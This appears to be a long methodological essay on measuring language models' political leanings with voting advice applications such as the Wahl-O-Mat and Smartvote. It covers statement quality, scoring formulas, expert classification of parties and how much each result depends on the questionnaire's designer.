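To study the statements builders produce, rather than the intentions in their guidelines, Van Camp and colleagues collected 954 of them from 26 applications. Nine builders had made these applications for national elections in nine countries between 2002 and 2012. Human coders recorded each statement's topic, whether it touched on one of two major political divides, whether it concerned the future or the past, and how it was worded. The researchers also collected the parties' answers. Two people independently coded a small share of the statements, and their agreement was good (an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement).

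The statements covered a very wide range of topics, as the builders had promised, but this variety made them less relevant. For 13 topics, the researchers compared each topic's share of the statements with its share of the parties' manifestos and found no significant relationship. Economic policy took up 23% of the manifesto text but only 4% of the statements. Public finances and taxes took up 5% of the manifestos and 14% of the statements.

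Some of this mismatch may come from the coding, because two separate projects did it and may have drawn the line between the economy and public finances in different places. Together, the two topics make up 28% of the manifestos and 18% of the statements. The weak correlation of −0.18 also depends heavily on the economy. Without that topic, the published shares give a correlation of about +0.3, which is also too weak to mean much with 12 topics. The safer conclusion is that VAAs give small topics a larger share than manifestos do and the economy a smaller one.

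About 25% of the statements concerned the economic conflict between left and right, such as a national minimum wage, and about 28% concerned the cultural conflict between conservatives and progressives. That leaves almost half that concerned neither, or more if some statements concerned both. For the Wahl-O-Mat, at least 44% concerned neither. A model can therefore agree with a left-wing party on many statements that have little to do with being left-wing, so a researcher who wants to turn a VAA result into a left–right position must first decide how to treat these statements.

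After the researchers set neutral answers aside and merged strong answers with mild ones, 93% of all statements separated at least one of the larger parties from the rest. About 31% of these separating statements split the parties evenly, while 20% set one party against all the others. In a set of 38 statements, a single party would stand alone on about seven. Anyone who takes the majority side on one of those seven moves closer to every party except the one standing alone. A party that often stands alone will therefore score low with most respondents, including moderate ones, so a model's low agreement with it is not by itself evidence that the model leans strongly to the opposite side.

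The wording was less satisfactory. The coders rated the statements as fairly concrete, at 2.51 on a scale from 1 to 3, but 17% were double-barrelled, meaning they contained two questions, or a policy together with an argument for it. In 2011, for example, Smartvote asked whether Switzerland should legalise the consumption of hard and soft drugs and their possession for personal use. Someone who would legalise cannabis but not heroin has no good answer. The coders were strict and also counted statements with a clause that only explained the context.

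Another 19% contained a comparison, such as "more" or "more heavily". An example is StemWijzer's 2002 statement that repeat offenders should get heavier punishments. Someone who answers "disagree" may find present sentences about right or too harsh, and the answer does not show which. This is a particular problem with language models, because the researcher often cannot tell which present situation the model is using for comparison.

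Van Camp and colleagues suspect that the demand for concreteness causes some of these faults. A writer who puts the policy, the amount and the date in one sentence easily ends up asking several questions at once. Wahlkabine fits this explanation, since its statements were very concrete and 32% of them were double-barrelled. Doe de Stemtest's statements were nearly as concrete, but only 10% were double-barrelled, so good editing can evidently avoid the fault.

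The applications in the study are now at least 14 years old, so newer statements may be better, although the share of double-barrelled statements did not decline steadily over the decade and peaked in 2010. StemWijzer's makers have responded to criticism of their methods by saying that the tool is for education, not science. The makers of the Political Compass likewise deny that theirs is a survey. Researchers who measure language models with either tool are using it for a purpose it was not designed for.

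### Whether parties answer strategically

Parties have a motive to misrepresent their positions, because they benefit from appearing near the top of more users' lists. People used the Wahl-O-Mat 25.9 million times before the 2025 election, according to Marschall. A party could give the popular answer on a policy it privately opposes, or choose "neutral" to avoid offending anyone. Van Camp and colleagues argue that vague and double-barrelled statements make this easier, because a party can later claim it was answering the other half of the sentence. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often it happens.

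Several features of the Wahl-O-Mat discourage parties from giving the popular answer instead of their real position. The answers are public, so journalists and rival parties can compare them with the party's manifesto. The political scientists who ask parties for revisions also make this comparison. In addition, a party answers about 80 statements without knowing which 38 the editors will keep, and if all the parties give the popular answer to a statement, the editors will drop it because it doesn't separate them. This also hides evidence of the problem, because the published tool leaves out the statements on which every party gave the popular answer.

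The limited evidence available suggests that parties are unlikely to misrepresent their positions wholesale. The foreword to Graichen reports that party positions derived from the Wahl-O-Mat match reference data very closely in some respects, which would be unlikely if parties routinely gave false answers. But the comparison cannot rule out that a party slightly misrepresented its views on two or three awkward statements, since this would have little effect on its overall position.

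A better test would compare a party's own answers with independent judgements on the same statements. For instance, the political scientists behind Party Check could code the parties' positions on the Wahl-O-Mat's statements. Researchers could also compare the answers with votes in parliament. A German tool called the Real-O-Mat already matches users to parties by their voting records instead of their promises. But a party in a coalition often votes for compromises it argued against, so a difference between its answer and its vote would not prove that the answer was dishonest.

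A few reversed party answers can affect small differences in a language model's agreement with parties, but they have little effect on large ones. If all 38 statements count equally, each reversed answer changes a party's agreement with the model by about 2.6 percentage points. GPT-4.1 agreed with the Greens only 3.3 points more than with the Left party, so two reversed answers could have decided which party came first. It agreed with the Greens almost 62 points more than with the AfD, and closing that gap would take more than 20 reversed answers.

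## How agreement with parties is calculated and turned into a political position

Voting advice applications use different formulas to turn answers into percentages of agreement. The formulas differ mainly in how much credit they give to answers that are close but not identical, so the party nearest to a language model can change with the formula even if all the answers stay the same. Each percentage measures the model's agreement with one party, not its place on a political scale, so calling the model left-wing requires a further step.

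### The formulas

Suppose a questionnaire has $n$ statements. Let $m_i$ be the model's answer to statement $i$ and $p_i$ the party's answer, where agree counts as 1, neutral as 0.5 and disagree as 0. The simplest rule counts identical answers:

$$\text{Exact match} = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of statements with } m_i = p_i}{n}$$

When a user agrees with a statement, StemWijzer gives a neutral party no points, the same as a party that disagrees, according to Rosema and Louwerse (2016) in *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications*.

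The Wahl-O-Mat gives partial credit. Its publisher sets out the points in bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022). A party gets 2 points for giving the same answer as the user (also when both are neutral), 1 point if exactly one of them is neutral, and 0 if one agrees and the other disagrees. The tool then divides the party's points by the maximum. With the coding above, a statement is always worth $2(1-|m_i-p_i|)$ points, so the percentage is

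$$\text{Absolute-difference score} = 100\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|m_i-p_i|\right)$$

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. Adding up these differences gives the city-block distance, named after the distance a pedestrian has to walk along a street grid. The same distance appears in euandi's *Calculating the nearest political party*, which explains a tool for European elections.

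Smartvote, the Swiss application, used the straight-line or Euclidean distance until 2025, according to smartvote's *Voting recommendation*. The full formula is in smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2019):

$$\text{Match} = 100\left(1-\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i}\left(w_i(v_i-c_i)\right)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i}\left(100\,w_i\right)^2}}\right)$$

Here $v_i$ and $c_i$ are the voter's and the candidate's answers to question $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the voter gives it, normally 1. On the standard questions, yes counts as 100, rather yes as 75, rather no as 25 and no as 0. The denominator is the largest possible distance, which a voter and a candidate reach if they give opposite extreme answers to every question.

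Smartvote has since changed to the city-block distance. In an example from Smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026), a voter answers yes four times and a candidate answers no, rather no, rather yes and yes. The differences are 100, 75, 25 and 0, which add up to 200 out of a possible 400, so the match is 50%. The old formula would have given about 36%. Anyone who compares a model's Smartvote percentages from before and after the change therefore has to recalculate one set.

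Barmettler, who gave the Smartvote questions to 66 models, used squared differences without the square root:

$$\text{Squared-difference score} = 100\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(m_j-p_j)^2\right)$$

The answers are Smartvote's values divided by 100, so they run from 0 to 1. Each $j$ is one comparison between the model's answer $m_j$ and a party member's answer $p_j$ to the same question, and $N$ is the number of comparisons. When the comparison is with a single politician and the weights are equal, this score and the old Smartvote formula always produce the same ranking, but the percentages can be very different. For example, a squared-difference score of 75 corresponds to a Euclidean match of 50 under the old formula.

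### A worked example

A model agrees with four statements. Party X agrees with three of them and rejects one. Party Y agrees with one and is neutral on the other three.

| Rule | Party X | Party Y | Nearest party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 75 | 25 | X |
| Absolute differences (Wahl-O-Mat) | 75 | 62.5 | X |
| Euclidean distance (Smartvote until 2025) | 50 | 56.7 | Y |
| Squared differences | 75 | 81.25 | Y |

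Which party is nearest to the model can depend on whether the differences between their answers are squared before being added up. Suppose party X differs from the model by 1 on a single statement, and party Y differs by 0.5 on three. The absolute differences add up to 1 for X and 1.5 for Y, so X is nearer. If the differences are squared first, X's total is still 1 but Y's falls to 0.75, so Y is nearer.

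Squaring the differences favours parties whose answers are never far off over parties that usually agree but sometimes completely disagree. A neutral answer gets three quarters of the credit for full agreement. This may be reasonable if "neutral" stands for a real compromise, such as a speed limit on some motorways only, but it is hard to defend if the party chose "neutral" to avoid the question.

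The middle of a scale may not represent a policy. Rosema and Louwerse use the example of a new road, which a town can either build or not build. Points between "for" and "against" may then show how strongly somebody feels. The directional theory of voting takes this view. Under this theory, answers count as +1, 0 or −1, and the two sides' answers are multiplied. In the example with X and Y, X would get 2 points and Y would get 1. Two neutral answers earn no points under this rule but full points in the Wahl-O-Mat.

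Rosema and Louwerse cite a 2012 comparison by Mendez in which the directional rule predicted users' real party preferences slightly better than Euclidean distance did. They add that predicting a vote isn't the purpose of a voting advice application. The same test can't be applied to a language model, because it has no vote to predict.

A researcher can check whether a result depends on the choice of formula by recalculating the scores with another one. Barmettler did this with absolute instead of squared differences, and each model's ordering of the parties stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.984). Squaring the differences therefore does not explain that study's finding that models agree less with parties further to the right.

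### Weights, skipped statements and missing answers

Wahl-O-Mat users can mark statements that matter to them, which doubles the points to 4, 2 and 0. If they skip a statement, it counts toward neither the party's points nor the maximum. In bpb's example, a user skips two of the 38 statements and doubles seven, so the maximum is 2 × 36 + 2 × 7 = 86 points. The four parties get 62.8%, 57.0%, 39.5% and 33.7%. Without the double weights, the same answers would give 62.5%, 54.2%, 43.1% and 37.5%. The weights don't change the order of the parties, but they widen the gap between the second and third from 11 percentage points to more than 17.

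A double weight has a larger effect in the old Smartvote formula, which is Euclidean, than in one that uses absolute differences. The weight is squared along with the difference, so the question counts four times instead of twice. Suppose the model in the worked example gives double weight to the statement that X rejects, and Y is neutral on that statement. With absolute differences, X and Y would tie at 60. With the old Smartvote formula, X would fall from 50 to about 24, while Y would fall only from 57 to 54.

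Studies of language models often count all statements equally because it is unclear whose priorities weights would express. Graham and colleagues divided each party's points by 76, the maximum of 2 for each of the 38 statements, but they weighted the points by the model's answer probabilities. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 60%, "neutral" 30% and "disagree" 10%, a party that agrees gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5 points, instead of the 2 it would get if only the most likely answer counted. GPT-4.1's 86.1% agreement with the Greens therefore does not mean that the two gave the same answer to 86% of the statements.

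Refusals are a harder problem. Barmettler entered 50, the midpoint, whenever a model gave no usable answer. The midpoint earns 75% of the credit under squared differences when compared with a politician's yes or no, so a model that refused every question would score at least 75 with every party. Barmettler limited this effect by excluding models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. The Wahl-O-Mat's points create a milder version of the same problem, since a model that answers "neutral" throughout should get at least 50% with every party.

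The Wahl-O-Mat may give no result for a model that answers "neutral" to almost every statement. In *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024) could not score the small Llama 2 model in English for this reason. A missing score is more informative here than a list of agreement percentages just above 50.

Leaving out the missing answers avoids this false agreement, but the percentage then depends on fewer statements. If a model answers only 20 of 38, each statement is worth 5 percentage points instead of 2.6. The model may also have avoided the statements on which it would have disagreed strongly with a party, so its score is not comparable with that of a model that answered all 38.

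### What happened to real users under different rules

In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) used real StemWijzer users' answers to recalculate their matches under different spatial models. A spatial model determines whether each statement counts as a separate dimension or several statements are first combined into an axis such as left–right. Most users would have received different advice under another model, and how often a particular party came first depended strongly on the method. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Louwerse and Rosema point out that even a tool without a map has such a model built into its calculation.

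Stockinger, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe*, cite this research when they say that recommendations may differ by up to 90% depending on the distance formula. They also stress that there is no established correct answer to whom someone should vote for. Without one, the research cannot show which users received the wrong advice.

In 2016, Rosema and Louwerse examined how the number of possible answers affects the matches between users and parties. They used De Stem Van, a Dutch tool for the 2014 local elections. Users and parties answered by moving a slider, which the software recorded as a number from 0 to 100. Rosema and Louwerse sampled 2,500 users from each of three municipalities and removed those who had pushed the slider to an extreme nearly every time, which left 7,318. They then converted all the answers to shorter scales and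 recalculated the matches, using Euclidean distance.

| Number of possible answers | Users with the same best match as on the full 101-point scale | Correlation of party scores with those on the full scale |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 89% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 71% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 64% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.61 |

With five answers, about a quarter of the users got a different top party, although the scores as a whole hardly changed. Similar parties often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny change can reverse their order. Rosema and Louwerse therefore recommend showing users a ranked list and not emphasising the best match. Researchers should likewise publish a model's agreement with every party, because the top party is the part of the result most likely to change under another scoring rule.

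The comparison between scales with two and three answer options matters most for language models, because researchers often remove the neutral option when testing them. Only 54% of users had the same best match on both scales. This figure comes from local elections with 25 or 26 statements, and national parties may be easier to tell apart. However, the study converted existing answers instead of asking people again. People may also answer differently when they see a different scale, which would make the best match change more often.

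City-block distance gave very similar results to Euclidean distance. Exact matching did much worse on long scales because it counts a user at 70 and a party at 71 as disagreeing, and its advice there looked almost arbitrary. It makes sense only for questionnaires with very few answer options.

### How high is a high score?

Agreement percentages also need to be compared with the score expected by chance, because even random answers produce substantial agreement. If two people answer the standard Smartvote questions at random, with each of the four answers equally likely, their expected score is about 69 with squared differences, about 56 with absolute differences, and roughly 44 with the old Euclidean formula on a long questionnaire. A model's score of 70 would therefore be close to chance with squared differences but far above it with the Euclidean formula.

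Barmettler calculated that even Swiss members of parliament from the same party have an average agreement of only 88.6%. Voters can be much further from their best match. In the Smartvote data that *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) analysed, many voters matched their top candidate at less than 70%, and the typical percentage depended on that candidate's party.

The scores for different parties are not separate pieces of evidence either. Two parties that gave identical answers would get identical scores from any model. With absolute differences, a model's scores for two parties can never be further apart than the parties are from each other. There is also a minimum for how similar two parties must be if a model is close to both:

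$$A_{XY} \geq A_{mX} + A_{mY} - 100$$

$A_{XY}$ is the agreement between the two parties, and $A_{mX}$ and $A_{mY}$ are the model's agreement with each. GPT-4.1 scored 86.1 with the Greens and 82.8 with the Left party, so the agreement between those two parties on the same 38 statements must be at least 68.9%. Rettenberger and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B, answering in German, matched the Greens at 88.2% and the Pirates at 86.8% on the 2024 European statements. The agreement between those parties must be at least 75%, so the model's score with the second party adds little information once its score with the first is known.

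A model's low score with one party can follow from its high score with another. If two parties gave opposite answers to every statement, a model's scores with them would always add up to 100, so its closeness to one party and its distance from the other would be the same finding.

Adding up scores for similar parties makes the problem worse. Rettenberger and colleagues averaged the models' agreement with each of 14 parties and divided the 720 seats of the European Parliament according to those averages. The Green group received 280 seats and the AfD's group 29. But the Green group contained the Greens, the Pirates, Volt, the ecological ÖDP and the satirical Die PARTEI, while the AfD was the only party in its group. The Green group's large share comes mostly from the number of parties in it, since it would have received more than 200 seats even if all 14 parties had scored the same.

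The parties' answers are public, so a researcher can easily calculate how much the parties agree with each other and report those figures beside the model's scores. Readers can then see whether 85% agreement with one party distinguishes that party from others with similar positions.

### Sorting parties with an expert survey

None of these formulas refers to left or right. In its 2019 description, Smartvote calls its voting recommendation politically neutral for this reason, in contrast to its graphics. One of those graphics, the smartspider, has eight axes, such as "liberal economy". Smartvote assigns questions to the axes and keys them, as the Political Compass does, by deciding whether yes or no counts as support.

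Researchers can classify the parties as left or right instead of classifying the answers to each statement. Ceron and colleagues sorted parties into left, centre and right using the 2019 Chapel Hill survey, in which political scientists rate the positions of European parties. They then counted how often a model's answers matched each party's and averaged the results within each group. The political scientists had rated the parties for other purposes, so nobody could have adjusted the labels to suit a result about language models.

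The method applies party placements from 2019 to questionnaires from elections between 2021 and 2023, so it assumes that the placements still held. Within a group, it also counts a party just left of the centre as much as one on the far left. If the average is unweighted, party size makes no difference either, and a tiny party counts as much as a governing one.

The direction of the statements can also distort the averages. Ceron and colleagues found that left and centre parties agreed with the statements more often than right-wing parties, so a respondent who always agreed would look closer to them. To account for this, they analysed the models' agreements and disagreements separately. The models were still closest to left-wing parties on the statements they rejected, which a habit of agreeing cannot explain.

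Borderline parties are also difficult to classify. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) describes both the Swiss Social Democrats and the Green Liberals as "center-left", but puts the Social Democrats in the left group and the Green Liberals in the centre group. This choice could easily change a conclusion. In Barmettler's data, agreement did not decline steadily from left to right for 37 of 66 models, most often because their highest agreement was with the Green Liberals. Whether such a model is closest to the left or to the centre depends on which group the Green Liberals are in.

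Barmettler ranks the six main Swiss parties from left to right, instead of using the three groups, and correlates this order with the model's agreement scores. The correlation is −1 if agreement falls with every step to the right. This method keeps more detail than three groups, but it needs an accepted order of the parties and ignores how far apart neighbouring parties are.

### Building a map from politicians' answers

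The other method is to look for patterns in politicians' answers. Barmettler used the answers of 184 members of the Swiss National Council to 67 questions. If there were only two questions, each politician could be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. Principal component analysis finds the line along which the points are most spread out. It then finds a second line, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. The calculation is the same with 67 questions, but the points are in 67 dimensions.

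The method works because political answers tend to go together. If politicians who want a minimum wage usually also want stricter climate rules, one number can summarise much of what they say on both. Each question gets a weight on each line, and a politician's position is

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{67} u_i\,(a_i-\bar a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the politician's answer to question $i$, $\bar a_i$ is the average answer of all 184 politicians, and $u_i$ is the question's weight. To place a language model on the map, Barmettler put the model's answers into the same formula. The models had no influence on the weights, so the map shows them in terms of the divisions between Swiss politicians.

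The calculation doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which answers are left-wing, but someone has to name the axes and choose their direction afterwards. Barmettler oriented the first axis so that the left-wing parties appeared on the left, and checked that the parties' order along it closely matched their accepted order.

The two axes capture 66.8% of the variation in the politicians' answers. They can also hide what is unusual about a model. For example, if the minimum wage and climate rules have equal weight on the first axis, a model that strongly favours one and strongly opposes the other is placed in the middle, beside politicians with mild views on both. If all politicians agree on a question, its weight is zero, so a model's answer to it does not affect the model's position, even if the model disagrees with every politician.

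The same answers can put a model closest to one party on the map and give it the highest agreement score with another. Barmettler's models were, on average, nearest to the Green Liberals and the centrist Die Mitte on the map, but their agreement scores were generally highest with the Social Democrats and the Greens. The results can differ because the agreement score uses every question and depends on how much a party's members differ among themselves, while the map uses only two combinations of the questions. The term "nearest party" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

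The centre of the map is the average position of the politicians in the data. Of these 184 politicians, 58 belong to the right-wing Swiss People's Party and 10 to the Green Liberals. A model to the left of the centre is to the left of the average politician in this sample, but not necessarily of the average voter. The centre could move after another election, even if every party and model gave the same answers.

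There are other ways to draw such a map. In January, smartvote (2026) described using correspondence analysis, a technique related to principal component analysis, for its political map. In a September method document, smartvote (2026) describes an algorithm called IXPLORE, which first gives every candidate a provisional position. For each question, it estimates how the probability of a yes changes across the map. It then calculates how plausible each candidate's answers would be at every point, moves the candidate to the centre of gravity of the plausible points, and repeats both steps until the positions settle. The shape of the map still depends on the candidates and the questions.

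Some VAAs use maps whose axes the designers chose beforehand, and these maps have a poorer record. In *Spatial models in voting advice applications*, Otjes and Louwerse (2014) examined tools that used the same two axes in many countries and found that these axes missed significant differences between parties. In a thesis on the scales behind such maps, Bruinsma judged most of the scales insufficient, partly because users did not always understand the questions or use the answer categories as intended. A map built from politicians' answers takes its axes from the country's own political divisions, but it cannot show a division that the questionnaire did not cover.

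## Which decisions each questionnaire leaves to its designer

Even a map calculated from politicians' answers depends on who chose the questions. Designer dependence is how far a result rests on such choices by the questionnaire's author rather than on the respondent's answers. Ceron and colleagues prefer voting advice applications to the Political Compass partly because they expect it to be smaller. They are thinking of one decision, whether each answer counts as left or right, but an author makes at least four others.

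### Five decisions

A designer who wants to ask about rents first has to decide whether the topic deserves an item, and then whether to write "the state should cap rents" or "landlords should be free to set their rents". The designer also has to decide which answer counts as left-wing (presumably agreeing with the cap), how many points it is worth, and which total counts as the middle.

The table shows who makes these decisions for the Political Compass and for the Wahl-O-Mat, a fairly typical VAA.

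| Decision | Political Compass | Wahl-O-Mat |
|---|---|---|
| Which items to ask | The makers chose 62 propositions and have hardly changed them since 2001 | Young voters and experts draft statements for each election, and the editors drop those that don't separate the parties |
| How to word them | The makers, who left some propositions vague on purpose | The editors, who aim for clear and precise policy proposals |
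| Which answer counts towards which side | The makers, in an unpublished key | Each party, by giving its own answer |
| How much each item weighs | The makers, in unpublished weights that differ between items | All statements count equally unless the user doubles some |
| Centre or point of comparison | A fixed point, (0, 0), set by the makers | The parties that the user selects; there is no centre |

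Even when all statements have equal weight, a topic counts for more if more statements concern it. If six of the 38 statements concern climate policy and two concern pensions, climate counts three times as much as pensions. The editors limit such differences by spreading the statements across topics, but someone still has to decide how to divide the topics.

Researchers who give a VAA to a language model often edit it again. Ceron and colleagues kept only the 60 of Smartvote's 75 questions that can be answered by agreeing or disagreeing. They also left out three of the 40 Hungarian questions because their annotator could not phrase an equivalent opposite, which they needed for their reliability tests. These are sensible technical reasons, but leaving out questions can change the mix of topics.

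### The argument for voting advice applications

The argument of Ceron and colleagues has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The author of the Political Compass rules on what each answer means politically.
2. A VAA compares the respondent's answers with positions that parties took.
3. Therefore, no author of a VAA has to classify answers as left or right.

They infer that VAAs offer "a more unbiased basis for measuring political leanings". In the rent example, a socialist party will probably support the cap and a free-market party will probably reject it. A model that supports the cap moves closer to the socialist party, without anyone having to decide how rent control relates to the left.

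The first premise is true, but other authors might well have chosen the same key. Faulborn and colleagues, who made the World Values Survey comparison, had two team members label 89 statements by whether agreement reflects the left or the right. The statements included the 62 propositions of the Political Compass. The two members' Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when two people always agree, was 0.77. If they used both labels about equally often, they disagreed on roughly one statement in nine.

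Most of the Political Compass key is therefore probably uncontroversial, although two people on the same research team may share assumptions that others would dispute. Now that the weights have been reconstructed, researchers can also test how much the doubtful items matter by reversing their keys and rescoring a model's answers.

The second premise is only partly true of the questionnaires that Ceron and colleagues used. In Hungary, experts assigned the answers to the parties. In Switzerland, candidates answered as individuals, and the researchers gave each party the answer that most of its candidates chose, so a party split 51 to 49 looks the same as a unanimous one. The questionnaires from these two countries contain 97 of the 239 statements.

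Coding a party's position is still a different task from deciding which political leaning an answer indicates. One of the Hungarian statements is that the voting age should be 16. A party's manifesto or its votes in parliament may show whether it supports this, but no document can settle whether supporting it is left-wing, because that depends on what "left-wing" means.

Experts disagree about where parties stand. In *An iterative expert survey approach for estimating parties' policy positions*, Gemenis proposes addressing this by having a panel of coders go through several anonymous rounds, and demonstrates the method with a voting advice application in Germany. Parties can also correct the coders, as they can with Vote Compass. International IDEA's *Policy Positioning Tool for Political Parties*, a guide for people who build such applications, includes a step for discussing differences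 with the parties.

There is some evidence that involving the parties helps. LSE (2021) reports a comparison of party positions in euandi, the European application, with those in the Chapel Hill expert survey. The two sources differed less for parties that had taken part in euandi's self-placement, and no other factor the researchers considered was significantly related to the differences. This may overstate the benefit, because the parties that take part could also be the easiest to place.

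The conclusion holds for calculating an agreement score, but the people who make VAAs still use the categories of left and right. According to StemWijzer's *Frequently asked questions*, the editors of the Dutch tool aim for a good balance of "left-wing" and "right-wing" topics, so they must have some idea of which topics belong to which side. A mistake here can bias the selection of statements, but it does less damage than a wrong scoring key because the parties' answers still determine who agrees with whom.

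Ceron and colleagues still rely on keying for part of their results, although the Political Compass is criticised for depending on this kind of judgement. To measure a model's position on whole policy issues, three annotators marked which of eight policies each answer supports. For example, agreeing that air traffic should be taxed more heavily counts towards environmental protection and restrictive financial policy, while disagreeing counts towards a liberal economic policy. The annotators agreed most on restrictive migration policy (a kappa of 0.88) and least on law and order (0.58). One of the study's most interesting findings, that left-leaning models also favour law and order, therefore comes from the category with the least agreement and from only 19 annotated statements.

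### Who decides that a party is on the left

Concluding that GPT-4.1 leans left because it agrees most with the Greens requires the further premise that the Greens are a left-wing party. Few Germans would dispute that premise, but other parties are harder to classify.

Ceron and colleagues grouped parties by their scores on the Chapel Hill survey's scale, which runs from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). They counted parties below 4 as left, those between 4 and 6 as centre and the rest as right. Parties at 3.9 and 4.1 therefore fall into different groups, although the experts rated them almost the same. For new Polish coalitions, the researchers averaged the scores of the member parties. The survey did not cover Switzerland, so they classified its six main parties using Wikipedia.

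This method requires classifying only a handful of parties, which is easier than classifying 239 answers, and readers can check the result. Other researchers can move the cut-offs to 3.5 and 6.5 and see whether the models still lean left. But each classification matters more, because a mistake about one party affects the comparison on every statement, while a wrongly keyed proposition on the Political Compass affects one answer.

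The analyst also chooses which parties to include. When the publisher of a VAA makes this choice, it can be challenged in court. All parties on the ballot have been able to take part in the Wahl-O-Mat since 2009, according to bpb's *Geschichte des Wahl-O-Mat*, but for years users could compare themselves with only eight of them at a time. The small party Volt objected, and in May 2019, shortly before the European election, a court in Cologne banned the tool until bpb revised it. DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019) reports that the court thought the limit disadvantaged smaller and lesser-known parties.

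The publisher, bpb, had argued that it could not technically include many more parties, but the court did not find this credible enough. bpb's *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, explains that "technical" referred to the educational concept and not to the software. The case ended in a settlement, and bpb committed to changing the tool. Users can now select all parties with one click.

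A party that objects to the comparison can therefore challenge it, at least when a public agency makes it. The court relied on the parties' constitutional right to equal opportunities. A researcher who compares a language model with the same parties has no duty to give them equal opportunities and may leave out half of them.

The choice of average is easier to overlook. Suppose a model agrees 85% with a large left-wing party, 55% with a small left-wing party and 75% with the only right-wing party. The plain average for the left is 70%, so the model looks closer to the right. Weighting the two left-wing parties by their vote shares, say 30% and 5%, raises that average to about 81%, so the model looks closer to the left.

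Researchers can deal with this by publishing the agreement score for every party, which lets readers calculate other averages. They can also test their own simplifications. For example, Ceron and colleagues merged strong and mild answers into one category and found that this hardly changed the distances between the parties. The correlation with the distances on the full answer scales averaged 0.96.

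Such checks require the publisher to release the answers and the scoring rule, as bpb does. Other tools may be less open. Stockinger and colleagues used publicly available information to assess several European applications against the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. They gave low scores on most requirements and concluded that more transparency was needed.

Letting the parties make decisions also creates a risk that they will answer strategically. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* examines how candidates, parties, the platform's operators and question designers could manipulate Smartvote. It identifies 11 vulnerabilities, using data from the 2019 and 2023 Swiss elections. The makers of the Political Compass may have their own political views, but they are not standing for election.

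### When the parties move and the model does not

A VAA measures how closely a model agrees with a set of parties, so the result can change with the parties even if the model stays the same. For example, a questionnaire might list ten proposals for public spending, numbered from most to least popular. Each party supports the proposals up to some point on the list and rejects the rest. A language model supports the first five. Its agreement score with a party is the share of proposals on which both give the same answer.

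| | Left party supports | Right party supports | Model's agreement with left party | Model's agreement with right party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Proposals 1 to 9 | Proposals 1 to 4 | 60% | 90% |
| Country B | Proposals 1 to 6 | Proposal 1 only | 90% | 60% |

The model gives the same ten answers in both countries, but it is closer to the right-wing party in country A and to the left-wing party in country B. People can make such comparisons with real parties. For the 2019 European election, bpb announced that VoteMatch Europe would let users compare their answers with the positions of parties in other member states.

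Country B could also be country A twenty years later, after each party has dropped three of its spending proposals. Someone who tested the same model at both times might report that the model had moved to the left, although it had not changed and the parties had moved to the right.

The editors prefer statements that divide the parties, which makes the change look even larger. In country A, both parties support proposals 1 to 4 and reject proposal 10, so the editors would keep only proposals 5 to 9. The model agrees with the left party on one of these five and with the right party on four, which gives scores of 20% and 80%. In country B, the editors would keep proposals 2 to 6, and the model would score 80% with the left party and 20% with the right.

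Both shortened questionnaires also leave out proposal 1, which all the parties support, and proposal 10, which none supports. A model could disagree with every party on either proposal without changing its scores.

A combination of views that no party holds causes a different problem. Suppose there are only two parties. One wants more welfare spending and lighter policing, the other wants less welfare spending and stricter policing, and the questionnaire has equally many statements on both subjects. A model that wants more welfare spending and stricter policing agrees 50% with each party. A model that agrees or disagrees at random also scores 50% with each on average. The Political Compass is better suited to this case because its two axes should place the first model in the authoritarian-left quarter and the second near the centre. With a VAA, the researcher has to look at the individual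 answers to tell the two models apart.

### What a fixed scale allows

The makers of The Political Compass argue that the left–right division between mainstream parties blurs as political establishments adopt the same free-market economics. They present their test as a way to compare different countries, and political figures past and present. Their account of recent history is debatable, but if a country's parties have converged in this way, measuring a model's agreement with them is a poor way to detect it. A fixed scale that counted support for the ten spending proposals would give the model five out of ten in both country A and country B.

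A fixed scale is most useful for comparing language models over time. If a researcher instead used the latest Wahl-O-Mat each time, the statements and party answers would change along with the model.

A researcher can avoid this by using one edition of a VAA for all models. GPT-4.1 and the ChatGPT of early 2023 both answered the 2021 Wahl-O-Mat, so their answers are comparable even though German politics has changed since. Such comparisons require the questionnaire and the party answers to stay the same, but they don't require left–right axes. However, an old edition becomes dated, as the Political Compass does. In 2026, a high score with the Greens on the 2021 edition still measures agreement with the party's positions from 2021.

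Comparisons across countries need a common questionnaire, such as the EU Profiler's. *Helping Citizens to Locate Political Parties in the Policy Space* (Gemenis, Mendez and Wheatley) presents the estimated positions of 231 parties in 28 countries on 30 issues from the 2014 European elections. Comparing a model's answers to the 30 items with these positions would show whether it resembles the left in one country and the right in another.

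The same coordinates on a fixed scale do not necessarily mean the same thing in every country either. Otjes and Louwerse found that VAA maps fit poorly when they use the same axes in every country. The Political Compass may have the same problem, although they did not test it. Debevc and colleagues recommend reading its coordinates as "relative positions within a static, historical framework".

A fixed key can also go out of date. Suppose an American author in 2001 counted support for tariffs as left-wing, because trade unions favoured them and most leading Republicans defended free trade. A Republican who supports Donald Trump's tariffs today would then earn points towards the left. A new edition of a VAA would avoid this problem, because each party would answer according to its current policy.

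### What a voting advice application removes, moves and keeps

A VAA removes only one of the five decisions, keying, and only when the researcher reports the model's agreement with named parties. If the researcher calls the model left-leaning, someone has to classify the parties instead. This is still better than an unpublished key, because the classification can come from experts who made it for another purpose, and readers who disagree with it can substitute their own.

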